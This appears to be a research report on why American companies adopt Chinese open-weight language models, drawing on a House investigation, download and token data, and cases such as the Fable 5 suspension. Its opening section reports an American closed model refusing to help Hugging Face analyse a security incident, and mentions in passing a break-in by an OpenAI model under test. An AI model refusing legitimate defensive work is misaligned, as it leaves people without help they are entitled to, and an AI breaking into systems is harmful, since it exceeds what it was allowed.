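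Companies also care about how easily they can train a model further. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) profiled four Chinese model families and found that their developers prioritised efficient models that others could adapt for many uses. An open-weight model can also be useful when a closed one refuses legitimate work. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) recounts how Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an OpenAI model that was being tested. Hugging Face first asked an American closed model to analyse the evidence, but the model flagged the request as attempted hacking and refused. The company then used the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own computers. This is a good argument for open weights, although an American open-weight model of similar ability might have worked as well.

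Self-hosting also removes the most obvious objection to a Chinese model, that customers' data might go to China. Buyers and regulators may still object to the model's origin. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash planned to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to cheaper Chinese models.

### The House investigation

Two Republican committee chairmen who want American companies to use fewer Chinese models have given the most detailed account of why companies use them. In a July 2026 letter to DoorDash, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China acknowledged that Chinese open-weight models can offer American companies strong performance, lower costs, more customisation and an alternative to relying on a few closed models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They had sent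 letters in April to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

The committees' 50-page report came out on November 20. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, they requested documents from the three companies, read their written answers and internal evaluations, and received briefings from them. They also held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics, consulted AI developers and security executives, and received classified briefings. This gave them access to records that outsiders rarely see, but the three companies aren't a representative sample of American business, because the committees chose firms they already suspected of using Chinese models.

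IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb told House investigators it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen "fast and cheap," according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

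DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had put 25 Chinese model families into use, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one, so sales figures would not include this use.

Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi base model and released it in March under its own name. Cursor's executives said that Kimi had done best in the company's own evaluations, according to Quartz. Quartz also cited a report that the finished product cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Customers used Composer 2 without knowing its origin, which became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Anysphere may have kept quiet because it expected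 some customers to mind.

The committees concluded that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption, and that no American open-weight model could compete on price and performance. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they cited an independent ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A general ranking is weak evidence about any particular job, since DoorDash's results changed a lot depending on which two models it paired. But a newer measurement also puts American open-weight models behind Chinese ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared each model with earlier closed ones and found that on December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. That 84-day gap could matter a great deal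 for difficult programming but hardly at all for summarising phone calls.

The chairmen had reasons to stress the lack of an American alternative. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they recommend a national effort to build one and want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. But the same finding also makes their proposed limits look more burdensome, because companies would have to give up models that have no equal replacement. This makes the finding somewhat more credible than if it had only helped their case. The companies' answers also call for some caution, because a firm under investigation for depending on Chinese technology has good reason to say it could easily stop.

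### The startups' letter

On July 22, 2026, a new group called the Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios to argue for keeping access to Chinese models. Nearly 200 companies signed, including Proton, which sells private email, and Y Combinator, which invests in startups. They asked for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide," according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, and for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. They also wanted the United States to have the world's best open-weight models.

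*Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports the founders' warnings that a ban on Chinese models would put hundreds of startups out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. The founders have a commercial interest in cheap models and in making a ban sound disastrous, and nobody has tested their prediction. If American open-weight models were nearly as good and as cheap as Chinese ones, most of these companies could switch to them and survive. So either the founders exaggerated or they agree with the chairmen that there is no good American substitute.

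However, the letter is about limits on Chinese models, not on American releases. The signatories' dependence on Kimi or Qwen is evidence that Chinese models are attractive, but not of what a company that now uses gpt-oss would do without it.

### The cost of switching

The technical part of switching models can be very quick. Software usually sends text to a model and gets text back through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and replies. Many hosts accept the same format, so a developer may only have to change a web address, an access key and the model's name. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (Dubach, 2026) describes using Moonshot's model inside Anthropic's coding tool. DoorDash designed its code reviewer so that engineers can replace either of its two models without rebuilding the rest.

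Finding out whether the new model is good enough takes longer. DoorDash narrowed about 1,000 past software changes down to the 105 in its test. Engineers judged whether the reported problems were real, and staff rechecked cases where the engineers and an AI judge disagreed. But a company has to do most of this work only once, so after it has a good test, it can try the next model with far less work.

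Companies also have to check their prompts, because instructions that work well for one model may confuse another. Custom training, or fine-tuning, is harder to move because it changes a particular model's weights, and those changes can't be copied into a model with a different structure. The company can reuse its training examples, but it has to train and test the new model. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, while it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

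Whether switching models saves money depends mainly on how much the company uses them. DoorDash's cheaper pair saved $1.56 per software change reviewed. If a switch costs $50,000 in engineers' time, a company that reviews 5,000 changes a month would save $7,800 a month and take more than six months to recover the cost. By then, a better model would probably be available. A company that reviews 50,000 changes a month would recover the cost in under three weeks. Large users therefore have more reason to keep changing models, unless they have built custom systems around one.

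These costs might slow a move to Chinese models after an American restriction, but they probably wouldn't prevent it. A company that had fine-tuned Llama could put off the choice until it wanted a newer model. It would then have to retrain and retest even if it stayed with Meta, so choosing Qwen might cost little extra.

### How much country of origin matters

Most of these companies seem to have little loyalty to American models. Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash all adopted Chinese models even though American open-weight ones were free to download. Quartz concluded that a model's nationality matters less to the market than whether it works well and costs less. Origin did matter to DoorDash for its most sensitive work, but much less for the rest. Some buyers, such as federal contractors, may rule out Chinese models at any price.

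If a company cares only about price and performance but needs to self-host or customise its model, it would probably replace a lost American open-weight model with a Chinese one, at least while the best open weights are Chinese. If it doesn't need the weights, it might choose a cheap American closed model instead. Companies that switched to Chinese models might also come back if an American developer released a better one.

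But these examples probably overstate how many users of American open-weight models would choose a Chinese one. Anysphere promoted Composer 2 as a cheaper rival to American closed models, and in DoorDash's test Kimi replaced Anthropic's Sonnet. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) likewise described companies leaving premium models for cheaper Chinese ones. The companies a restriction would displace have so far passed up free Chinese weights, so companies that chose a model because it was American are probably overrepresented among them.

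## How use moved from Mistral to Llama to Qwen and DeepSeek

Public records cover far more developers than the three companies Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. They show that the most popular open-weight models have changed twice since 2023, first from Mistral's to Meta's Llama, then to Qwen and DeepSeek. The most useful account is *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026.

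### What the measures count

Nobody knows how many people use an open-weight model, because the model's developer receives no data from self-hosted copies. Researchers instead count downloads from Hugging Face, derivatives published there, and tokens processed by OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to models from many companies.

Download counts can overstate how much people use a model, because a download is any request for the model's files and programs make many of these requests. Software teams run automatic tests that may fetch a small model every time an engineer changes some code. The largest study of download records, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025), covers 851,000 models of every kind. It gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, which downloads a model called OPT-125M for its tests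 although hardly anyone uses that model. To reduce the distortion, the study uses internal logs that count at most one download per user per model per day, and its main results exclude downloads of models more than a year old.

Download counts can also understate use. A company may download a model once and serve millions of customers from that copy, so Airbnb's assistant could have started from a single download.

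Small models get most of the downloads because they are cheap to run and convenient for testing. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Across all of Hugging Face, the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters (Hugging Face, 2026). Download totals therefore mostly reflect models that a restriction based on a capability threshold would not cover.

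Lambert and Brand correct for size with what they call the Relative Adoption Metric. They take a model's downloads *t* days after release and divide them by the downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age:

*score* = *downloads of the model after t days* / *downloads of the tenth-ranked model after t days*

Qwen3.5-4B, for example, scored 4.8 after 30 days because it had 2.4 million downloads and the tenth-ranked model of its size had 500,000. Results for large models are mixed. GLM-5 scored 20 after 30 days, but DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 never reached 1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still scored 20 after 180 days.

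Derivatives are better evidence that somebody chose a model deliberately, because making one takes some work. Lambert and Brand count a new model as a derivative if its publisher names a tracked model as its parent. They exclude models with five or fewer downloads and those merely converted to run on a personal computer. But a hobbyist's experiment counts as much as a commercial product, and a company's private fine-tune doesn't count at all. Totals also depend on how broadly derivatives are defined. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in the Qwen family in March 2026, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged "Qwen".

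Token share measures how much models are used, so it responds much faster than downloads when users switch models. Its main weakness is that OpenRouter suits developers who like to compare models and change them often. Its data also leave out model developers' own services, cloud platforms and self-hosted models, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) points out. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's figures but decided against it, partly because the figures favour models that have no API elsewhere. Lambert and Brand did use them, but had figures for only the ten most-used open models each month, so a model developer whose customers were spread over many models would look less popular than it was.

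Token counts also don't measure how many people use a model, because an AI agent sends its earlier instructions and results back to the model at every step. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. A few companies running agents all day can therefore use more tokens than thousands of people asking questions.

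Lambert and Brand found that the available measures correlate strongly with one another. This is a good reason to trust the direction of the trends, but a much weaker reason to trust their size.

### Three leaders in three years

Mistral led first. In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives were adapted from its models, mainly Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, while about 10% were adapted from Chinese developers' models.

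Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August. Lambert and Brand attribute this to Llama's licence and range of sizes. Mistral kept publishing models, but by February 2026 European developers together had 4% of new derivatives.

Qwen's share of new derivatives was 1% in January 2024. Its rise began with Qwen2.5 that September and continued with Qwen3 in April 2025, the month Meta released Llama 4. From May 2025 Qwen's share never fell below about 40%, and by February 2026 it was 69%, while Llama's had fallen to 11%. *The ATOM Report* puts Meta ahead for the second half of 2024, although it also dates Qwen's lead among derivatives to "as early as June 2024", a month whose unusual figures it attributes mostly to spam.

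Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. Cumulative totals include every earlier download, so they lag well behind changes in use. At the beginning of March 2025, American models led by 177 million downloads to 97 million. Five months later, Chinese models led by 23 million. They had gained 103 million on American models, or about 20 million a month, so they must have led in monthly downloads for some time before July. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads and American models had 723 million.

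The change on OpenRouter was faster and larger. Meta had 37.4% of the tokens processed by leading open models in January 2025 and none by August. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 accounted for as much as 75.6% in June. By January 2026, DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1%, and a model that the electronics company Xiaomi had released only in December had 27.2%. Chinese developers together had 72.7%.

Lambert and Brand link Meta's collapse to Llama 4, which probably did disappoint many developers. But Llama's share had already peaked in January, the month DeepSeek released R1 and three months before Llama 4 came out. Meta then published few models over the next year. Developers' interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to research that Hugging Face cites, so a company can lose its position just by no longer releasing models.

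Llama remained in use, however. Its zero on OpenRouter means only that no Meta model was among the ten most-used open models there. After Qwen passed it in cumulative downloads in September 2025, Llama gained another 152 million downloads by March 2026, or about 25 million a month. In May 2026 the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was still the most downloaded model of its size, almost two years after its release. Automatic tests may explain many of these downloads, but some developers were evidently content with old American weights.

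### How long adoption lagged behind quality

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one there in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Artificial Analysis's index, which combines scores from standard tests, shows the lead changing hands at about the same time. The adoption measures followed:

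| Measure | Chinese models ahead | Lag after December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New derivatives | by May 2025 | at most 5 months |
| Tokens among leading open models on OpenRouter | by June 2025 | at most 6 months |
| Cumulative downloads | late July 2025 | 7 months |
| Qwen's cumulative downloads against Llama's | September 2025 | 9 months |

The first two lags are upper limits because the numbers in Lambert and Brand's text don't show which month the lead changed. Monthly downloads would also show a shorter lag than cumulative ones.

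Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption because people choose the best open model by default. That fits OpenRouter, where the models that displaced Llama had beaten it in the rankings. OpenRouter customers don't need their own hardware, so they can try a huge model as easily as a small one.

Arena rankings explain downloads and derivatives less well. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for most people's computers, and most of the growth in downloads came from Qwen's small models. DeepSeek has 47% of the downloads of models above 250 billion parameters, while Qwen has 44% of those below 10 billion. Qwen's rise among derivatives also began with Qwen2.5, three months before any Chinese open model led on Arena. Developers were probably looking for the best model they could run, and comparing each country's strongest model does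 little to show which one that was. The lags are best treated as rough evidence that users can move to a foreign competitor in well under a year.

### Why the published figures disagree

Reports differ widely on the Chinese and American shares of Hugging Face downloads. OODA Loop's *China leapfrogs US in global market for ‘open’ AI models* gave 17% for China and 15.8% for the US, citing the study by Longpre and colleagues. Hugging Face's own review of the year put China's share at 41%, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gave the corresponding American share as 36.5%. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race and the price to pay* gave 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the US.

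The first pair is low because Longpre and colleagues assigned 57.6% of the downloads to no country. Those downloads were of models uploaded by unaffiliated users or international online groups, many of which repackage other developers' work. One such account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of the downloads, more than all American developers combined. If it repackaged a Qwen model, downloads of that version didn't count as Chinese.

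The two pairs of shares seem to describe nearly the same situation with different denominators. Leaving out the 57.6% of downloads not credited to any country raises China's share to 17.1 / 42.4 = 40.3% and the American share to 15.8 / 42.4 = 37.3%. These are very close to Hugging Face's 41% and 36.5%, which cover a slightly later year, from February 2025 to February 2026. Hugging Face's shares leave only 22.5% for everyone else, but the same article attributes about half of all downloads on the platform to developers with no clear home country. Its shares therefore presumably exclude most of those developers, or credit their models to the country where the original model came from.

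The first pair also covers only downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Some reports suggested a broader scope, including The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*, which described 17.1% as China's share of all downloads in that period. For the period since June 2020, Longpre and colleagues give the United States 27.5% and China 6.3%.

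The third pair covers popular models in their first year after release and leaves only 13.9% to unaffiliated users. Its raw counts look very high. If China's 2.7 billion downloads were 44.2% of the total, there were about 6.1 billion downloads in 2025, whereas the study by Longpre and colleagues covers 2.2 billion over five years. That study counts at most one download per user per day, which probably explains much of the difference. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), using the study's public dashboard, counted more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, but Lambert and Brand counted only 476 million for all Llama models by March 2026. Absolute download numbers from different sources are therefore not worth comparing.

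Based on figures in *The ATOM Report*, Chinese language models gained about 1,053 million downloads between March 2025 and March 2026, while American ones gained 546 million and European ones 98 million.

| Source | Chinese | American | Models counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 17.1% | 15.8% | all kinds, created within the year; over half credited to no country | Aug 2024–Aug 2025 |
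| Hugging Face, daily.dev | 41% | 36.5% | all kinds | Feb 2025–Feb 2026 |
| The Decoder | 44.2% | 27.9% | popular models in their first year | 2025 |
| Lambert and Brand (calculated) | 62% | 32% | about 1,500 language models | Mar 2025–Mar 2026 |

China leads in every row, by 1.3 to 30 percentage points. The last row is the most relevant to the dispute over restrictions, because nobody is proposing to restrict the old image classifiers and text-sorting programs that make up much of Hugging Face. But that row also depends most on one company's very small models.

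### The figures for 2026

*Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) cites Hugging Face figures from August 2026 showing 418 million downloads so far that year for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. The 3 billion in the headline is Alibaba's own count for six months and shouldn't be compared with those figures. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, an unusually strong month that included a new release. Even at that rate, six months of downloads would total about 920 million. Alibaba may have included downloads from other platforms or downloads of models that other people derived from its own.

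The same August report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, 4.7 times as many as for Llama, according to Constellation Research. Developers were adding 180 to 210 a day. But The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that none of the 25 most downloaded models of all time was released in 2026, so that ranking is a poor guide to what people are choosing now.

More recent data comes from OpenRouter, which processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026. Six of its nine most-used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and handled 19 trillion. Yicai Global reported that this was the thirtieth week in a row that Chinese models had led. Even if the roughly 80 trillion tokens handled by lower-ranked models had all gone to American ones, the American total would be only about 99 trillion, still less than the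 Chinese total. A year earlier, only one of the top nine models was Chinese.

A single DeepSeek model accounted for 65 trillion of those tokens, or 31% of the platform's total. It is cheap, and agents use enormous numbers of cheap tokens. OpenRouter reports that open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in the week of November 23, but closed models still received nearly three-quarters of spending. In software implementation, the largest category by spending, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the money and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro received 10.1%, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026). Like DoorDash, many developers seem to pay more for American models when the work is difficult.

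These totals don't show where the users are. Hugging Face notes that people tend to use models from their own region most, so part of the Chinese lead may reflect a larger number of developers in China. Figures for American companies avoid that problem, and CNBC published the best-known ones in July 2026. According to CNBC's figures, as reported by Quartz (2026), Chinese models had received more than 30% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since February 8, with a peak of 46%, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. These figures cover only traffic on OpenRouter, not American business in general, though headlines often omit this.

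Higher figures followed within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported a record 58% by mid-July. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cited about 60% from Bloomberg and an estimate of 63% for the first week of July from GuruFocus, a financial data company. A 63% share in early July is inconsistent with a record of 58% in mid-July, so the sources must have counted differently. All of these figures describe the same marketplace, so they don't independently confirm one another.

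OpenRouter's American customers may not be typical, because most companies buy AI in other ways. Ramp, which handles business spending, found that only 6.1% of its customers who pay for AI were paying for a platform like OpenRouter in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

In September 2026, the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 400 people who make decisions about AI at American companies and together control more than $4 billion of AI spending. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), reports that Chinese models received 89% of these companies' spending on open models. Kimi had 61%, DeepSeek 15% and GLM 11%. Open models of all kinds accounted for 19% of the companies' tokens, up from 11% a year before but far below the 78% on OpenRouter. They cost about $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70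 for closed models, so they would have received only about 4% of spending on tokens.

American companies that pay for open models mostly pay for Chinese ones, but most of their AI use still involves closed models. In the survey, Llama had 7% of spending on open models and Qwen had 3%, although Qwen has nearly twice as many downloads as Llama and several times as many derivatives. Kimi, not Qwen, looks like the obvious replacement for Llama if only spending is counted. However, the spending figures may miss self-hosted models such as Airbnb's Qwen.

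### Willingness to switch

The records leave little doubt that developers will switch to another country's model if it is better or cheaper, and they make it harder to argue that most would refuse Chinese models on principle. The leading open models came first from France, then the United States, then China. Both changes happened in less than two years, and no law forced developers to switch. In about a year, American companies on OpenRouter went from sending Chinese models almost none of their work to sending them a large share. The founder of one American startup, Lindy, said it had moved all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek-V4 because the Chinese model was ten times cheaper, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

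They don't give a diversion share, however, because no American restriction on open weights was in force at the time. Llama remained free to download, so its users gained a new option without losing the old one.

The fall in Llama's share of new derivatives, from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, doesn't prove that anyone stopped using it. Suppose developers publish 100 derivatives in one month, 44 of them based on Llama, and later publish 400 a month, still with 44 based on Llama. Its share would fall from 44% to 11% without anyone leaving. The actual fall surely reflects both departures and new arrivals. American models were downloaded 546 million times in the year to March 2026, up from 177 million in the previous sixteen months.

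OpenRouter's data has the same problem on a larger scale, because the number of tokens it processed grew 25-fold in a year. Agents now generate most of the traffic, and many of the tasks they do for DeepSeek's customers never ran on an American open-weight model. Some of the companies that did switch, like Lindy, had been using American closed models, which a law against publishing weights would not affect.

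Estimating the diversion share would require tracking the same users before and after they lost a model and recording where each went. OpenRouter's account records might make this possible whenever a host stops serving an American open-weight model, but monthly totals don't separate former Llama users from people who have just started using AI.

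## What happened when American models were withheld, withdrawn or newly released

Users have lost or been denied access to American models several times. Meta withheld its vision models from European developers, OpenAI cut off China, and the US government forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. These events are better evidence of cause and effect than market trends, because the models became unavailable for reasons unrelated to their quality. The release of two American open-weight models, gpt-oss and Nemotron 3 Super, lets us test the effect of adding models instead. If new American models take users from Chinese ones, removing the American models would probably send many of those users back.

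### Meta's vision models in Europe

In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, which included two small text models and two larger models that could also interpret images. Anyone could use the text models, but Meta did not license the vision models to people living in the European Union or to companies based there. It blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Llama 4 had the same exclusion, which covered every model in the family because they could all interpret images.

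The rule applied only to developers. A startup in Lyon could not build a product on the vision models, but people there could use an American company's product that contained one.

European developers had good alternatives. Alibaba had released Qwen2-VL, which also reads images, a few weeks before Llama 3.2, and Mistral released Pixtral 12B in the same month as Llama 3.2. Developers could also ignore the licence and download a copy of Llama 3.2 that somebody else had uploaded. As of May 2026, Lambert and Brand recorded 17.9 million worldwide downloads of the smaller Llama 3.2 vision model, 30.2 million of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, and 64.6 million of Qwen2-VL's successor of the same size. Pixtral was not among the ten most downloaded models of its size.

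These totals show that Qwen's vision models were more popular than Meta's even though most developers were free to use Meta's, so Europeans who picked Qwen2-VL might have done so even if Meta's had been available to them. The totals don't show what Europeans chose, however. Llama 4 isn't on any of Lambert and Brand's top-ten lists either, so losing it probably made little difference to European developers, few of whom would have needed a replacement.

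The Llama 3.2 text models provide a baseline for measuring the licence's effect, because Europeans could use them freely. Suppose Europeans made 20% of the text models' downloads but only 5% of the vision models'. The licence would then have deterred about four in five of the Europeans who would otherwise have downloaded a vision model. If the European share of Qwen2-VL or Pixtral downloads rose at the same time, that would suggest some of them switched to those models. Hugging Face's download logs, broken down by country, could supply these numbers.

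This case partly resembles an American restriction on open weights, because a group of developers lost the right to use American weights while Chinese ones remained available. But Europeans could still use vision models from other American companies, such as Google's Gemma 3. A restriction on all American developers would remove those too, and there would be no published copies for anyone to use. Even a perfect measurement of the European case would therefore probably understate how many people would move to Chinese models under a broad restriction.

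### OpenAI's cut-off of China

OpenAI had never officially sold its API in China, but many Chinese software developers used it in their products through intermediaries or servers abroad. In late June 2024, the company told them it would block traffic from unsupported countries starting July 9. Some could still get OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which continued to offer them to eligible Chinese customers.

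Within days, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were offering free tokens and help with switching to their models. The offers show that these companies expected many customers to be looking for a new supplier and thought switching was technically manageable. They don't show how many developers accepted or found another way to access OpenAI. The companies' account records would show how many new customers joined in July 2024 and whether they stayed after using up their free tokens.

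Chinese developers had few American models to choose from, and that hasn't changed. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its models in mainland China or Hong Kong in June 2026. Chinese suppliers also had advantages at home that they lack elsewhere, such as local support and familiarity with Chinese regulation. A very high share of these developers may have moved to a Chinese model, but that share would be a poor guide to what companies outside China would do.

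The product was also a closed model, so the developers lost a service but could still run open-weight models themselves. They could have downloaded Llama, then the most popular open-weight family. If many did, the cut-off moved users to American open weights, the option that a US restriction would remove.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models is much better documented. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12 but kept its other models available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had come out three days earlier, and it returned on July 1.

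Companies had adopted Fable 5 quickly. Vercel's gateway passes requests from other companies' software to AI models. In its first four days, Fable 5 received 22 requests through the gateway for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best model, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026).

**Programmers on GitHub**

The best evidence of where individual users went comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), which followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 on GitHub, a site where people share and edit code. Programmers submit their changes there as pull requests, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a label naming the model that helped. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of these programmers' Claude-labelled pull requests named it. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8.

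The 74.6% leaves out everyone who moved to another company, because a programmer who switched to GPT or GLM would stop producing Claude labels. It therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of Fable 5's users stayed with Anthropic.

Hua's other figures suggest that at least roughly a quarter of the work done with Fable 5 visibly moved to other Claude models during the suspension. In Fable 5's first three days, 16.5% of all the programmers' pull requests had a Claude label. If 82.3% of those named Fable 5, it accounted for 13.6% of all their pull requests, and other Claude-labelled work accounted for 2.9%. During the suspension, Claude-labelled work without Fable 5 rose to 6.6%. That increase of 3.7 percentage points equals 27% of Fable 5's earlier share.

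The other 73% can't be traced. The programmers may have used Claude without the label, used a competitor's model or written the code themselves. But the share of pull requests with a Claude label was the same during the suspension as before Fable 5 came out. The simplest explanation is that most of the programmers went back to working as they had in May.

They also had little reason to look beyond Opus 4.8. It scored 10.8 percentage points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, but Hua estimated that having Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within a week by only 1.4 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3. In a sample she checked, 95% of pull requests were merged by their own authors, so the merge rate mostly measures whether programmers were satisfied with the work, and they were apparently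 about as satisfied with Opus 4.8.

**Traffic and spending**

A blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), used OpenRouter's traffic data and reached a different conclusion, that Z.ai's GLM models had taken most of the share Anthropic lost. Anthropic's share of tokens on OpenRouter fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last week of June.

The post's numbers don't support this well. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens a week over that period, while GLM's rose by about 1.9 trillion, roughly six times as much, so most of GLM's growth must have come from elsewhere. OpenAI's traffic rose by about 0.6 trillion, twice Anthropic's loss, so all of the lost traffic could have gone there instead. Anthropic also handled more tokens in the last week of June (5.6 trillion) than in the first week, before Fable 5 existed (about 4.6 trillion, based on its share).

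The timing also counts against the post's conclusion. On Monday, June 15, the first working day without Fable 5, GLM's traffic was 50 billion tokens, below its usual 63 billion. It jumped to 262 billion the next day, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.2. A strong, cheap new model would have attracted users anyway. Still, the suspension may have made them more willing to try it. In an announcement Gordon quotes, Z.ai took advantage of the suspension by saying it believed in "a different path" at a time when leading models could suddenly become unavailable.

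On Vercel's gateway, some spending seems to have moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, another American company. Anthropic's share fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. Chinese developers of open-weight models received less than 4% of spending, although their models processed 29% of the tokens. The June figures include eleven days before the suspension, and Anthropic's 61% was in line with its share in April, so the change may have had nothing to do with Fable 5.

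Vercel also reports that the number of customers using GLM-5.2 grew much faster than the number of tokens they sent it. Many companies evidently tried the model without giving it much of their work. Technology analyst Poe Zhao predicted this pattern in Chen and Soni's July 2 Reuters article on GLM-5.2's rise. He expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement" of OpenAI or Anthropic.

**After the return**

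Users would not have come back to Fable 5 if they had found something better. In the two weeks after its return, only 26.9% of the Claude-labelled pull requests in Hua's sample named it, but another 33.7% had a label without a model name, mostly because of one programmer's custom settings. Excluding pull requests without a model name, Fable 5's share was about 41%, still half of what it had been.

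Anthropic had changed the product in the meantime. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that new guardrails sent some routine coding tasks to Opus 4.8 and that subscribers faced usage limits on Fable 5. Anthropic had also released another model, Sonnet 5, the day before. Programmers could therefore have used Fable 5 less even if they wanted it as much as before.

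By August, OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in spending by American businesses, according to *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026), which cites Ramp's data on more than 70,000 companies. OpenAI had released its GPT-5.6 models more widely in July, so the suspension is only one possible cause.

**How far the comparison goes**

The records suggest that most displaced users stayed with Anthropic or switched to another American service, and that a minority tried Chinese open-weight models. Nineteen days was too short to see much more. Tiezhen Wang, formerly of Hugging Face, told Chen and Soni that moving a company's AI systems usually takes several months, and Anthropic had promised to restore access as soon as possible. Few businesses would start such a move to replace a model they had used for three days and expected to get back.

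None of these records separates American customers from foreign ones, who had more reason to worry. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Gordon that companies and governments would look at models from outside the United States, including Chinese models and those from Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere. But Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI. A host such as OpenRouter could resolve this by tracking the accounts that used Fable 5 between June 9 and 12 and reporting, by country, which models they used over the next three months.

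The suspension differs from a restriction on open weights mainly because Fable 5's users never had its weights. They already bought the model as a service, and another American service could do almost the same job. Users who must self-host could not switch to such a service.

But the case does resemble a restriction on models above a capability threshold, because weaker American models stayed available. Fable 5's users accepted a weaker model from the same company because it was good enough for their work and needed no new set-up. Users of American open weights might do the same for a while, but they would have more reason to leave as the gap between the permitted American models and the newest Chinese ones grew.

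### The arrival of gpt-oss and Nemotron 3 Super

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Nvidia followed in early 2026 with Nemotron 3 Super, which also has about 120 billion. These releases gave strong new options to anyone who wanted an American model of these sizes, including Qwen and DeepSeek users.

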